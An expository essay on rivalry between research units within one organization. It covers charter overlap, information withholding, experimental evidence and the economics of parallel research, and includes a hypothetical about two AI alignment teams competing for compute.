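# The costs of competition between research units in the same organization

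## What competition between sibling units is

Competition between sibling units is rivalry between two or more units of the same organization that answer to the same headquarters and draw on the same budget. The units can be product divisions, national subsidiaries or research laboratories. Large drug companies often run several research units side by side, and Google kept two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. Headquarters here means whoever divides the money, staff and equipment among the units. That may be a chief executive, but in a research organization it is just as likely to be a research director or a committee. *An Evolutionary Theory of Intra-Organisational Competition* (Lingblad and Birkinshaw, 2001) complained that neither academics nor practising managers had given such competition due attention, and argued from a review of the literature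 that it was more widespread than people usually realize.

Each unit has a charter, the area of work that the rest of the organization recognizes as its responsibility. Much of what management scholars know about charters comes from *The Evolution of Intracorporate Domains*, for which Galunic and Eisenhardt (1996) followed ten divisions of a large high-technology multinational for 18 months and interviewed more than 80 people there. They describe a charter as a division's "turf" and found that charters move between divisions. Divisions that were starting a new business sometimes lost it, partly because they were failing at it and partly because sibling divisions were competing for it. Fast-growing divisions gave up side businesses to concentrate on their main one. Mature divisions lost even their core business once their skills and culture no longer suited the industry. Only the young divisions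 lost charters through rivalry, so a unit whose charter shrinks has not necessarily been outcompeted by a sibling.

Units also compete for money. A company that wants funds has to persuade investors or a bank, while a unit inside the company has to persuade headquarters. Economists call this second process an internal capital market. Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, explains that a bank can refuse a loan, but headquarters has control rights over the projects it funds, so it can move money from one to another. Stein calls this "winner-picking" and shows in a model that it can create value even when headquarters cannot raise more money in total, because the same sum goes to better projects.

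The best economic case for making units compete for funds depends on headquarters picking well. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) restate the reason for optimism that it will, which is that even a chief executive who enjoys running a large organization should want it to be as valuable as possible for its size. They doubt that this settles the matter, because the managers below the chief executive have aims of their own.

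### Rivalry over budgets and rivalry over charters

Two units can compete for a budget even if they work on unrelated subjects. If headquarters has a fixed sum to divide between a chemistry group and a software group, giving more to one leaves less for the other. Charter overlap is the extent to which two units are responsible for the same work. It can exist without competition for money, as when two laboratories with secure funding work on the same technical problem. *Competition From the Inside Out* (Salvatore, Hughes and Stewart, 2021) gives everyday examples of both: departments compete for budget, while research teams compete to develop the company's next product by different technical approaches.

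In research, competition for funding and competition to solve the same problem tend to occur together, because the team whose approach loses usually loses its funding too. They still need different remedies. Guaranteeing three years' funding would make the competition for money much less intense, but both teams would still be working on the same problem. If the organization instead redrew their charters to separate the work, they would still compete for funding.

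There is also some evidence that units behave differently under the two kinds of competition. In *Social Structure of "Coopetition" Within a Multiunit Organization* (2002), Wenpin Tsai mapped the relations among the units of one large company. Units with more informal contact shared more knowledge when they competed for market share, a commercial form of charter overlap, but not when they competed for internal resources. The study covers only one company and one outcome, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason to treat the two kinds of competition separately.

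The literature often treats overlap and competition as one thing. Chambers (2015), in *Dynamic, inter-subsidiary relationships of competition and collaboration*, a doctoral thesis based on 98 interviews in three multinationals, defines competition as rivalry for products, markets, technologies and resources, but also includes parallel or overlapping activities of any kind. The addition is questionable, because overlap need not produce hostility. Ingram and Yue (2008), in *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation*, make this point about separate firms. Scholars commonly define competitors as actors who want the same resources, but such actors also have a reason to cooperate, either to enlarge the supply or to keep others away from it. For example, hotel managers in Sydney who were friends sent each other guests when their own hotels were full. Ingram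 and Yue conclude that perception and social identity influence whether actors compete or cooperate more than the overlap itself does.

The same mixture occurs inside firms. Chambers cites two printer technologies at Hewlett-Packard that competed for the same customers for several years while their developers worked together on common components. It seems, then, that rivalry can easily start when charters overlap, but whether it does depends a good deal on what headquarters rewards.

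### The forms that overlap takes

Julian Birkinshaw of London Business School wrote about the subject in *Strategies for managing internal competition* (2001), then published a theory of it with Mats Lingblad in *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm* (2005). The 2005 paper gives two common cases: business units that make competing products, and product development groups trying to solve the same technological problem.

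Ericsson's company history, *A never-ending battle*, gives a good example of technological competition. Every change of generation in mobile telephony set off a fight within the firm. Åke Lundqvist had built his unit, SRA, from almost nothing into a leading participant in the first, analogue generation. He was sceptical of the digital standard GSM because it was new, difficult, expensive and highly uncertain, while the analogue business kept improving. His scepticism was reasonable, since the evidence from his position favoured the old technology.

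Birkinshaw and Lingblad define competition inside the firm as overlap between the charters of two or more units, and describe two forms of it. In a *dynamic community*, charter boundaries change often. Units overlap because the organization is creating options for itself in a changing environment, so several groups try things before anyone has decided which group will own the result. In *coexistence*, the boundaries are fixed and the overlap lasts. It arises from economies of scope (it can be cheaper to run two related businesses inside one firm than in two) and from the wish to cover several segments of a market, each with its own unit.

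In Chambers's summary of the framework, competition should grow when the market is changing more and its products are more varied. Overlap is also more likely where units make their own decisions and where capabilities are *fungible*, meaning that one unit could readily turn its skills to another's work. Shared norms should reduce competition, since people who think a change of charter is good for the whole firm will accept losing some territory.

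Chambers also reports a study by Fong and colleagues that gives some support to the point about fungible skills. As the gap in plant and operating ability between subsidiaries in China and Taiwan narrowed, competition between them rose, because the Taiwanese subsidiary could now see a threat to its survival.

Birkinshaw and Lingblad did not test their propositions in that paper. If they are right, competition between units should be common in research laboratories, and more often fluid than settled, because researchers usually choose much of their own work, their skills transfer easily between problems, and nobody knows in advance which method will succeed. In an earlier conference paper, they argued that internal competition begins as variation under uncertainty and lasts until internal selection ends it. On that account, overlap in a laboratory is supposed to be temporary, but a headquarters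 that puts off choosing may end up with a permanent overlap it never planned.

### Why managers permit it

Executives can redraw charters, but they often leave the overlap in place. Sometimes they have not noticed it or want to avoid the argument. There are also good reasons to keep it. Chambers reports that Birkinshaw credits internal competition with giving firms flexibility under uncertainty, challenging old practices and beliefs, and motivating people who see a competitor nearby.

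When nobody knows which of two techniques will work, funding both gives an organization the flexibility to use whichever does. The parallel attempts can be worth much more than their combined cost.

The challenge to settled views is subtler, and has some evidence behind it. *The Next Generation* (Taylor, 2010) is a field study of high-technology firms in which a new technology threatened the one in the firm's existing products. Companies traditionally judge projects that develop such technologies by their success in the market, and most fail by that standard. But Taylor found that the competition influenced the threatened groups to build the new technology into the next generation of their own products. A project that fails in the market may therefore still have been worth its cost because of its effect on a rival group. It is hard to show with a field study of this kind that the older groups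 would not have adopted the technology a little later anyway. Still, anyone looking for duplication in a research budget could easily cancel a project whose main benefit appears in another unit's products.

But Chambers also lists the usual complaints about too much internal competition: duplicated resources, an incoherent strategy, turf wars and public embarrassment. Too little competition is also harmful, since the organization may miss a new market or technology. So organizations usually have to decide how much competition to allow, and when. In another of Chambers's examples, General Electric's research arm has teams of aircraft engineers compete at the detailed design stage, while trying not to disrupt the collaboration that the finished product needs.

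### Disagreement, accident and outside competitors

Several things resemble rivalry between sibling units but have different causes. People in a laboratory are most likely to confuse rivalry with scientific disagreement. Researchers who share an office and a grant may dispute for years whether an effect is real, while rival units may fight over a new building even though they agree on every scientific question. A rough test is to ask what happens to a unit if its sibling turns out to be right. The dispute is a disagreement if the unit's members would only have to change their minds, but rivalry is involved if the unit stands to lose staff, money or territory, and the scientific argument is then harder to take at face value.

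Accidental duplication is also different from competition. Two units may run the same experiment because neither knew about the other's, and a decent directory of projects would solve that problem. Rival units can keep duplicating each other's work even when they know about it, because each wants to be the one that has the result.

Competition between sibling units differs from competition between firms mainly because the units share a headquarters. Headquarters can order them to share their data or merge their laboratories, and it can move budget from one to the other. Their rivalry is therefore partly a result of its choices, and impressing headquarters can become an end in itself.

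Competition between firms also affects competition within them. *Essays on intrafirm and interfirm competition* (Hallila, 2024) includes a study, written with two co-authors, of MotoGP motorcycle riders from 2004 to 2020. The theory was that riders would compete less with colleagues when their firm faced a threat from other firms, and more when it faced an opportunity. The data largely supported this. The riders were individuals with their own careers to consider, so whether whole laboratories respond in the same way is a guess.

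### What to count as a cost

A fair estimate of the costs of competition compares it with an alternative that uses the same people and money. There are two obvious alternatives. Headquarters could merge the units, or it could keep them separate and stop them from competing by giving each its own charter and a budget that does not depend on the other's performance.

These are different baselines and they give different answers. Let *M* be the value of the research that the merged unit would produce, *S* the value from separate units that do not compete, and *R* the value from the same units as rivals. Then

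*M* − *R* = (*M* − *S*) + (*S* − *R*)

The term *M* − *S* is the loss caused by the boundary between units. People with different managers on different floors miss each other's results even without any ill will. The term *S* − *R* is the loss caused by rivalry. If the merged unit would produce 20 useful results a year, the separate units 18 and the rivals 15, then the boundary accounts for two lost results and rivalry for three. Someone who compared the rivals only with the merged unit would wrongly blame competition for all five.

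Either term can also be negative. If rivalry makes people work harder, or keeps the organization from relying entirely on the wrong technique, *R* may be larger than *S*. Competition is then a net benefit, even though it can still have real costs, such as needlessly repeated experiments.

The merged unit in any such comparison has to be an ordinary one, with office politics and people competing for promotion, rather than an ideal team. Nobody can observe *M*, *S* and *R* together, because an organization has only one structure at a time. Researchers have to compare different companies, or the same company before and after a reorganization, or ask managers what they think would have happened. All of these methods leave room for other explanations.

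### Two teams and 100 units of compute

To illustrate these definitions, suppose that an AI company has two alignment teams, which work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The interpretability team studies the computations inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. The oversight team designs ways for people, often with the help of other AI systems, to check a model's work and catch bad behaviour. Headquarters is a research director, who decides each quarter how to divide 100 units of compute (computing power for training and running models) between the teams. Each team starts with 50.

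At first the teams have separate charters and compete only for the budget. If interpretability goes up to 60 units, oversight goes down to 40, even if their projects have little to do with each other. Then both teams start working on how to tell whether a model is lying. The interpretability team looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, while the oversight team has a second model cross-examine the first one's answers. Their charters now overlap, and they still compete for the budget. The director can compare the two methods directly and may well wonder whether the company needs both, so a good result from one team can now be used as an argument for cutting the other.

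The merged baseline for this company is a single team of the same people, under one lead, with all 100 units. The non-competing baseline is two teams with 50 units each, guaranteed for, say, two years, with lie detection in only one team's charter. This removes most of the reason to compete, but it also prevents the director from moving units between teams. If the interpretability team makes a breakthrough in March and could use 70 units to follow it up, she cannot give it the extra 20.

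## Withholding information from other units

A unit withholds information when it doesn't share something that another unit in the organization could use, although it could do so with little effort and knows, or could easily guess, that the other unit would want it. Besides refusing outright, a laboratory can withhold information by circulating a result after the budget meeting instead of before it, or by describing a method without the detail that makes it work.

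Units often fail to share knowledge simply because it is hard to pass on. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot easily write it down, such as a technician's feel for when an instrument is about to fail. Mahnke points out in *Does Knowledge Sharing Pay* that passing on such knowledge takes time and may require people to meet in person. Mahnke also describes a separate problem, the fear that other subsidiaries competing for reputation and resources will exploit whatever they receive.

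A unit may also not know that others want its knowledge. In *Knowledge Flows Within Multinational Corporations*, Monteiro found that knowledge typically moves among an "in crowd" of highly capable subsidiaries, while an isolated minority rarely takes part. The isolated subsidiaries also performed worse than the rest, but it is unclear whether the isolation or the poor performance came first, since a weak subsidiary probably has less knowledge that others want.

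*Knowledge sharing in organizations* (Hansen, Mors and Lovås, 2005) studied 121 product development teams and split knowledge sharing into three stages: deciding whether to look for knowledge in another subunit, the effort of finding it, and the effort of transferring it. Networks within teams and networks between units affected these stages differently. Rivalry could plausibly interfere with any of them, and measuring only how much two units share won't show which. For example, a team might not ask another unit for help because the question would reveal what it is working on.

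The remedy depends on why units fail to share information. A directory of projects helps when other units do not know about a laboratory's work, and a month's secondment can transfer a skill that is hard to explain in writing, but neither gives a unit a reason to help its rival.

### When it pays to share

The incentive is easy to write down. Let *V* be the value to the whole organization of passing on a result, and *a* the fraction of that value which comes back to the unit that shares it, as credit or as easier work later. Let *B* be the budget that the units are competing for, and *d* the fall in the unit's chance of winning it once the sibling has the result. The unit gains by sharing if

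*a* × *V* > *d* × *B*

Suppose sharing a result would gain the organization 10, of which the unit that found it would receive 1. Sharing would also lower that unit's chance of winning a budget of 40 by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 2. The unit would be 1 worse off overall, so it withholds the result, and the organization forgoes the gain of 10. The unit's expected loss of 2 would not be a loss to the organization, because the budget would go to another of its units instead.

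With these numbers, the unit would share if it captured more than a fifth of the value, if the contested budget were smaller than 20, or if sharing lowered its chance of winning that budget by less than 2.5 percentage points. Headquarters can therefore encourage sharing by rewarding units that help others, guaranteeing part of their funding, or making sure that the originator keeps the credit. If a unit's budget is not at stake, even a very small reward should be enough to make it share.

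Units may be as likely to withhold important results as trivial ones. A more valuable result probably helps the rival more, so the unit's loss from sharing it (*d*) tends to rise with its value to the organization (*V*). If both double, the unit is just as unwilling to share, and the organization loses twice as much when the result is withheld.

*Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) uses an old example from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The US Drug Enforcement Administration divided its "buy money" for drug investigations among its regions according to their past arrests. Heroin might enter from Mexico, pass through Detroit and be sold in Boston or New York, so six regions had an interest in one network. Each had a reason to keep its leads and informants to itself, because sharing a case meant sharing the credit and, its staff believed, getting less money. The scheme pushed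 agents towards street-level arrests, even though most of them would have preferred bigger cases.

Herrera and colleagues also describe PepsiCo, which once ran Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC as separate, competing divisions. Managers rarely talked to other divisions for fear of giving away trade secrets. One estimate put the savings lost through poor coordination of purchasing, property and data management at $100 million a year. Rivalry accounts for only part of that, because separate divisions on good terms would surely have missed some of those savings.

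### Laboratory experiments

People rarely admit to withholding information, so experiments are especially useful for studying it. Herrera and colleagues built a game in which one player, the originator, controls a project and can keep it, hand it over to a partner or share it. Both players benefit from the total output, but only one wins a prize, and whoever contributes more is more likely to win it. Sharing increases output, but the originator risks losing the prize to the partner. In the experiment, 192 people at Columbia University played 60 rounds with changing partners, while the experimenters varied the originator's productivity and the size of the prize.

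For originators of middling productivity (0.75, against 0.95 for the partner), the better choice depended on the size of the prize. If the prize makes up 80% of the total reward, the game's payoffs imply that by sharing, such a player gains 0.095 from the partner's output and loses 0.056 in expected prize money. If the prize makes up 95%, the gain falls to 0.024 and the loss rises to 0.067. The players' choices largely matched these incentives. Middling originators kept the project to themselves at most 8% of the time at the smaller prizes, and 84% of the time at the largest.

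The weakest originators and those as productive as the partner rarely kept the project. Those who kept it were mostly good enough to do the work alone but could expect to lose to the partner. Pairs earned 31% of the maximum possible payoff where the model predicted a turf war, compared with 89% where it predicted collaboration.

But some competition helped. When the prize was small, many players did not work. Payoffs for the middling pairs rose as the prize grew to 80% of the reward and fell only when it reached 95%. These players were also sharing control of a whole project, which is a larger concession than sending a colleague some data.

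*The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations* (Rao, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on information sharing, in which 718 people played salespeople in groups of six. Each player pitched a company's 20 software products, three at a time over 15 rounds, to work out which customers valued most, then repeated the task at two more companies. After each round, players chose which colleagues could see their results, but two players could see each other's results only if both had agreed to share.

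Players earned an average of $6.80 for their own sales. In half the groups, the top three players also won a bonus of between 10 and 50 cents. Players in the groups without a bonus shared about 60 times out of a possible 70 at the first company. When there was a bonus, they shared about 9 fewer times there and about 12 fewer at each of the other companies. Rao also raised or lowered customer demand in some groups, but this had no effect on sharing. A shortage alone does not seem to make people secretive, at least if they are not competing over what is left.

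This result fits poorly with the sharing condition, which predicts that these players would share. Hiding results brought no expected financial benefit, and the extra earnings from freely exchanging information were larger than the bonus. Players also appear to have hidden results deliberately, since those with the bonus spent longer on the screen where they made the choice. When Rao asked everyone what strategy they would recommend to a friend, among those who mentioned sharing, players with the bonus were much more likely to advise limiting it. Players with the bonus showed no more sign of frustration or hostility than the others.

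Rao leaves two explanations open. The players may have expected their colleagues to hide information and so hidden their own first, or they may have taken the bonus as a sign that the experimenter wanted them to compete. If the second is right, managers should be careful with rankings, because staff may respond to what headquarters seems to want from the ranking as well as to the money attached.

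The drop in sharing did little obvious harm. The bonus had no direct effect on how well people played, although a fall in demand hurt performance only in the groups with the bonus. Some of what units tell each other is presumably worth so little that withholding it hardly hurts the organization.

Other experiments have given mixed results. Rao describes one by Berger and colleagues (2019), in which people who had learned how they ranked at solving a maze were less likely to give the solution to a newcomer. In another, by Heursen (2023), people could pay a small fee to broadcast a test answer, and a correct answer earned everyone 25 times the fee. Those who had earlier competed for a bonus shared as often as those who had not, possibly because the competition was already over. All of these were short games between individuals, and a laboratory with a history and a director may behave differently.

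### Evidence from companies

*Technology transfer within MNEs* criticizes much of the theory on how technology moves between subsidiaries for assuming that the subsidiaries cooperate. It argues that the success of a transfer depends on whether they do.

The most directly relevant study is Tsai's *Social Structure of “Coopetition” Within a Multiunit Organization*, which found that informal contact was associated with more sharing between units competing for market share, but not between units competing for internal resources. Tsai also found that centralization, the extent to which senior managers make decisions themselves, was associated with less sharing.

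The sharing condition suggests a reason for the difference between the two kinds of rivals. Informal contact makes it easier to find out what a colleague needs and to explain it, so it removes unintentional causes of withholding. It does not change what a unit loses when another unit wins the budget. Two units that sell to the same customers may still have secure funding, and then informal contact can increase sharing. This is only an interpretation, and there are more mundane ones. Contact and sharing can each cause the other, and if no effect appears in a single company, there may have been too few units to detect it.

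The result on centralization is harder to interpret, because Chambers (2011), in a review of 51 sources, cites studies in which centralized decision making was associated with more collaboration between business units. Both findings could be right, since headquarters can order two units to run a joint project but cannot easily order them to share a result it has never heard of. The review also includes two case studies from the British food and drink industry in which relationships inside an organization were less collaborative than those between separate organizations.

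Rao reviewed the surveys and found that competition was associated with hiding knowledge in some but not in others. Most asked people how competitive they felt or how competitive they were by temperament. Only Tsai used an objective measure of whether one party's gain was another's loss. None of the surveys reported how respondents' pay was determined, so it is hard to tell what they stood to lose by sharing knowledge.

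The kind of rivalry probably matters as well. *Modeling team knowledge sharing and team flexibility* (2014), a study of 141 knowledge-intensive teams, distinguishes "hypercompetition", roughly the urge to win no matter what, from competition as a way to improve. The two affected knowledge sharing differently. But the competition was between members of the same team, so applying the finding directly to whole laboratories would be a stretch.

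Mudambi and Navarra, in *Is knowledge power?* (2004), argue that knowledge flows within a multinational are a key source of a subsidiary's bargaining power, which its managers can use to pursue their own ends and influence how the firm distributes its resources. They have this power because key managers can resign or decline to use their contacts on the company's behalf, even though the subsidiary itself cannot normally leave its parent. Data from a sample of high-technology subsidiaries in the UK strongly supported the theory.

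A subsidiary gains bargaining power by regularly sending useful knowledge to its sister units, because they come to depend on it. Keeping quiet, as managers sometimes do to make themselves irreplaceable, leaves it with little to bargain with. strategy+business' *How Subsidiaries Can Gain Power in Multinational Corporations*, summarizing later work by Mudambi and two colleagues, advises managers who want more influence to stay engaged with the company's other businesses while looking for new knowledge outside. Those who neglect their sister units can expect less attention from the home office. An ambitious subsidiary may do best to share finished results generously but withhold the know-how that produced them, in which case it would seem very open to anyone who counted its reports.

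### Rivals who learn from each other

A serious objection is that rivals have good reason to watch each other closely, while a unit with no competitor may not care what its neighbours are doing. In the surveys Rao reviewed, including Tsai's, competition was associated with more knowledge seeking. Taylor's field study of high-technology firms found that established product groups can learn a lot from a rival technology. Drug companies also benefit from spillovers between research programs.

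Rivals may also have selfish reasons to share ideas. Herrera and colleagues describe a model by Stein (2008) in which two competitors take turns having ideas. Each is willing to reveal an idea if the other can build a better one on it and pass that back. A unit that shares then gets a return from its rival as well as from the organization, and in the earlier illustration a return worth more than 1 would make sharing the better choice. In the model, this exchange works when both competitors are skilled and their ideas complement each other.

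Field research gives this some support. Chambers reports that Martin and Eisenhardt (2010) compared successful and unsuccessful collaborations between business units. The units had started all the successful ones themselves, because they expected their own business to benefit. Collaborations started by the corporate centre did badly. So headquarters does not have to make its units selfless to get them to help each other.

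In Rao's game, competition reduced how much information players shared but left their demand for it roughly unchanged. At the first two companies, players with the bonus tried to look at their colleagues' results less often, apparently because they knew there would be less to see. That difference disappeared once Rao allowed for how much they had shared, and at the third company players with the bonus were slightly keener to look.

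Watching a sibling unit also reveals more about its successes than its failures. A unit can see a successful demonstration and try to copy it, but it cannot see the approaches that failed beforehand, and the sibling has little reason to share them.

### Remedies

Urging units to share information is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In the later thesis on three multinationals, Chambers warns senior managers about promoting a culture of collaboration while their accounting policies and incentive systems set subsidiaries against each other.

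Rewards for helping have better evidence behind them. In several experiments that Rao reviews, people shared less under competitive rewards than under cooperative ones. Steinel and colleagues (2010) also included people whose pay depended only on their own performance. Total sharing was similar under all three schemes, but people were more likely to share the important items under cooperative rewards, and no less likely to share them under competition than under individual pay. These results suggest adding a common reward. In Rao's own experiment, competing for a few cents reduced sharing compared with a neutral scheme, which is a reason to remove the contest. Rao doubts that managers can cancel out a competitive reward by adding a larger one for helping, because people do not divide their effort in proportion to the money.

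*How to get teams to share information* (Collins, 2016) describes research by Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak on drug companies, where executives use information from project managers to decide how to divide money. Managers are more open about a project's failings when they share a group reward than when they compete for resources. But Oraiopoulos points out that if the only reward is collective, the head of one of five departments might as well let the others do the work.

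Staff rotation, transfers between units and joint training are popular suggestions. The evidence that Chambers collected concerns trust and shared vision, and doesn't directly show whether units would tell a rival about a failed experiment. Tsai and Ghoshal (1998) found that such measures were associated with greater trust but not with a shared vision, while a later study by Barner-Rasmussen and Björkman got different results. If informal contact does little to increase sharing between units that compete over resources, as in Tsai's company, rotation may not help much either.

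More contact between competing units can even reduce effort. In an experimental tournament between teams, Strassmair and a co-author found that people worked harder when they could chat within their team, but less hard when they could chat with the opposing team and so could collude. Whether that is bad depends on what the effort was for. An organization may benefit if two of its laboratories agree to stop racing each other to the same result.

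Some organizations create joint bodies. The Drug Enforcement Administration set up task forces for investigations that crossed regions, but its regional offices were reluctant to lend their best agents. *Managing coopetition in multi-unit organizations* (Séran, Fernandez and Chappert, 2024) describes a package of technical and social controls meant to ease tensions between two business units at a large French bank. The controls increased the competition instead, and the bank had to adapt them. In a more hopeful example, Collins reports that Roche kept its own research and development separate from Genentech's after buying the company in 2009, but formed a committee of senior scientists and managers for cancer immunotherapy, where it thought the separation was getting in the way. The account comes largely from Roche and includes no measure of whether sharing increased.

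The evidence for shared records is the weakest. Chambers cites a study of American manufacturers by Sanders (2007), which linked the use of e-business technology to collaboration between departments. But Sanders measured collaboration partly by whether departments used an integrated database, which Chambers rightly calls tautological. Rao's game is more informative, though it was not designed to test record-keeping. Sharing took one click, and players with the bonus still often chose not to share. Units would have the same choice with a voluntary database. Headquarters would probably have to require units to make entries before anyone knew the experiment's result.

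## Duplicated research: waste or insurance

When two laboratories keep their results from each other, each is likely to repeat some of the other's work. Some of this repetition can be useful, because a second team working on an unsolved problem raises the chance that somebody solves it. An organization may benefit from funding several teams before adding another would cost more than it is worth.

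### What another team adds

Let *V* be the value of a solution to the organization, *p* each team's chance of finding it, and *c* the cost of a team. Suppose for now that one solution is enough and that the teams are independent, meaning that one team's failure doesn't change the chances of the others. The *n*th team then makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so its expected value after costs is

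*V* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) − *c*

With *V* = 100, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 10, this gives:

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value the last team adds | The same, less its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 36% | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 49% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 59% | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 8.2 | −1.8 |

The organization should fund four teams, because a fifth would lose money on average. There is still a 41% chance that all four fail. If any team succeeds, usually only one will, and the other three teams' budgets will look wasted even though it was right to spend them.

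Getting the number of teams slightly wrong doesn't matter much. Three teams together are worth 18.8 after costs and four are worth 19.0, so stopping at three loses only 0.2. Funding only one team, which is worth 10, is a much bigger mistake.

A more valuable solution justifies more teams. If *V* were 1,000, the organization should fund 14. A lower chance of success can also justify more teams, but only when the solution is valuable enough. With *V* at 1,000, six teams would be enough if each had a 50% chance. With *V* at 100, cutting each team's chance from 20% to 10% would make even the first team worth no more than it cost.

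### Why rivals duplicate too much

If teams decide for themselves whether to work on a problem, too many are likely to work on it. One more team may win credit that another team would otherwise have won, which benefits the team but not the organization.

Suppose credit for the solution is worth 100, successful teams draw lots for it, and each team that joins gives up other work worth 10. With eight teams competing, each can expect credit worth 10.4, so the eighth gains by joining, but it adds only 4.2 to the expected value of the research to the organization. A ninth team would stay out because it could expect only 9.6. After subtracting the work given up, the expected value to the organization is 3.2 with eight teams, compared with 19.0 with four.

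*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches a similar conclusion about competing firms with a simple probability model. Some duplication is justified under uncertainty because it makes success more likely, but competition can push duplication too far. Unlike a market, headquarters can refuse to fund another team on the same problem, but only if it knows what everyone is working on. It may not know this in laboratories where researchers choose their own problems.

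### Teams that fail together

Teams in one organization are rarely independent. They tend to hire similar people and read the same papers, and they may share a director with firm views about what works. With two teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is

2*p* − (the chance that both succeed)

If the two teams are independent and each has a probability of success *p* of 0.2, both succeed 4% of the time, and at least one succeeds 36% of the time. If the second team copies the first exactly, both succeed 20% of the time and both fail otherwise, so the second team costs 10 without raising the chance of at least one success above 20%.

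In between, the second team pays for itself only if both teams would succeed less than 10% of the time, which means it must fail in more than half of the cases in which the first team succeeds. A team that succeeds only when the first one fails adds the full 20, more than an independent team would. So headquarters might reasonably prefer a weaker team with an unusual method to a stronger one that would duplicate the first team's work.

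Even very different methods can fail for the same reason, because the problem may have no solution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can be solved, and that each team would then have a 40% chance of solving it. Each team's overall chance is still 20%, but if the first team fails, that is some evidence that the problem can't be solved. The second team therefore now adds 12 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the third only 7.2, so the organization should fund two teams instead of four.

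Choosing different methods on purpose can be hard. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, especially in the pure sciences. Two teams that know the same options and judge them alike will probably pick the same one, much as AI agents working in parallel can converge on the same ideas.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

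Richard Nelson contributed most to the economics of parallel research, which he studied at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that examined development policy for the US Air Force. His 1961 article begins with the example of an imaginary fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the calculations.

The Air Force can build prototypes of several designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good, and the test shows whether it is. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months, but it still ends in a usable aircraft. The Air Force develops only one design, and picks a good one if it has found any.

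With a single prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype costs $10 million more, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which cuts the expected cost of the later work by $12 million. The expected total falls to $88 million, and the aircraft is ready about seven months sooner. A third prototype raises the total to about $91 million and saves another four months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice.

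In this argument, unlike the one about four teams and a prize of 100, the Air Force is sure to get its aircraft. The extra prototype is worth building because it is a cheap way to avoid spending $100 million on a poor design. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND memorandum, recommended parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development for the same reason. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the whole system's cost.

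The saving depends on stopping the losing designs after the test. If the Air Force had fully developed both designs because neither team would give up, the second prototype would have led to at least $50 million in extra spending.

### One attempt at a time

Nelson compared several simultaneous prototypes with a single one. Scherer objects that the Air Force could instead build one prototype, test it, and start on a second only if the first is poor. With a limit of three prototypes, this approach lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than for any number of prototypes built at once, but raises the expected time to 65.7 months.

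Building two prototypes simultaneously costs the Air Force $7.6 million more than the alternative but shortens the wait by about 15 months. Parallel work is therefore the better of the two options if saving a month is worth more than about half a million dollars.

The same objection applies to the four teams. If the organization lost nothing by waiting, it could fund one team at a time until one succeeded. This would take five attempts on average and cost 50, leaving a gain of 50 instead of 19. That assumes, optimistically, that it can keep finding new approaches with the same 20% chance of success. Still, the case for duplication is much weaker when an organization isn't in a hurry.

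Often the best plan is a mixture of simultaneous and successive trials. Scherer calculated the most profitable schedules for problems where each trial has only a 1% chance of success. In one case, the best simultaneous plan had 108 trials and a 66% chance of at least one success. Spreading the work over two periods allowed for up to 174 trials, because a success in the first period would make the second unnecessary. This raised the chance of success to 83%, but the average time rose from 1 year to 1.42 years. Moving from one period to two raised profits a good deal, but adding a third or fourth made little difference.

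Scherer found in 1966 that it is cheaper to start with a few projects and add more if they fail. If each project had a 5% chance of success, the best schedule for reaching a 95% overall chance within six periods was to run 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods.

The case for running projects one after another is stronger if a failed project shows the next team what to avoid. Parallel work makes more sense if the teams can learn from each other as they go. Rival units that hide their failures lose some of both benefits, because later teams repeat the mistakes and teams working at the same time never hear about them.

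### How organizations have used parallel research

Scherer acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence of how often organizations fund parallel attempts. Most of the well-known examples are projects that succeeded, so the strategy may look better than it is.

Some cases of duplicated research show how badly experts can predict which approach will succeed. In December 1941 the leading candidates for producing fissionable material for the American atomic bomb were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. In 1942 the project supported five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, later produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge proved too difficult to develop, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. If the project had funded only one of the two leading candidates, it would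 have had an even chance of picking the centrifuge.

*Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011) gives a less favorable example of parallel research. The US military issued a dozen research contracts to find ways of packing transistors into a much smaller space, and none succeeded. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which had seen the demand, invented the integrated circuit instead. Fairchild's predecessor had repeatedly tried and failed to win one of the military contracts. The dozen attempts may have been less varied than their number suggests because the same customer chose them all, though the contractors may also just have been unlucky.

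Comanor and Scherer think drug research needs many parallel attempts. About one in five drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval in the United States. In Scherer's earlier simulations, 10 to 20 parallel attempts were worthwhile at that success rate, provided there were enough promising candidates. When the chance of success was 1 in 100, as many as 200 could be worthwhile if the eventual benefits were large. Drug companies usually face even longer odds before clinical trials.

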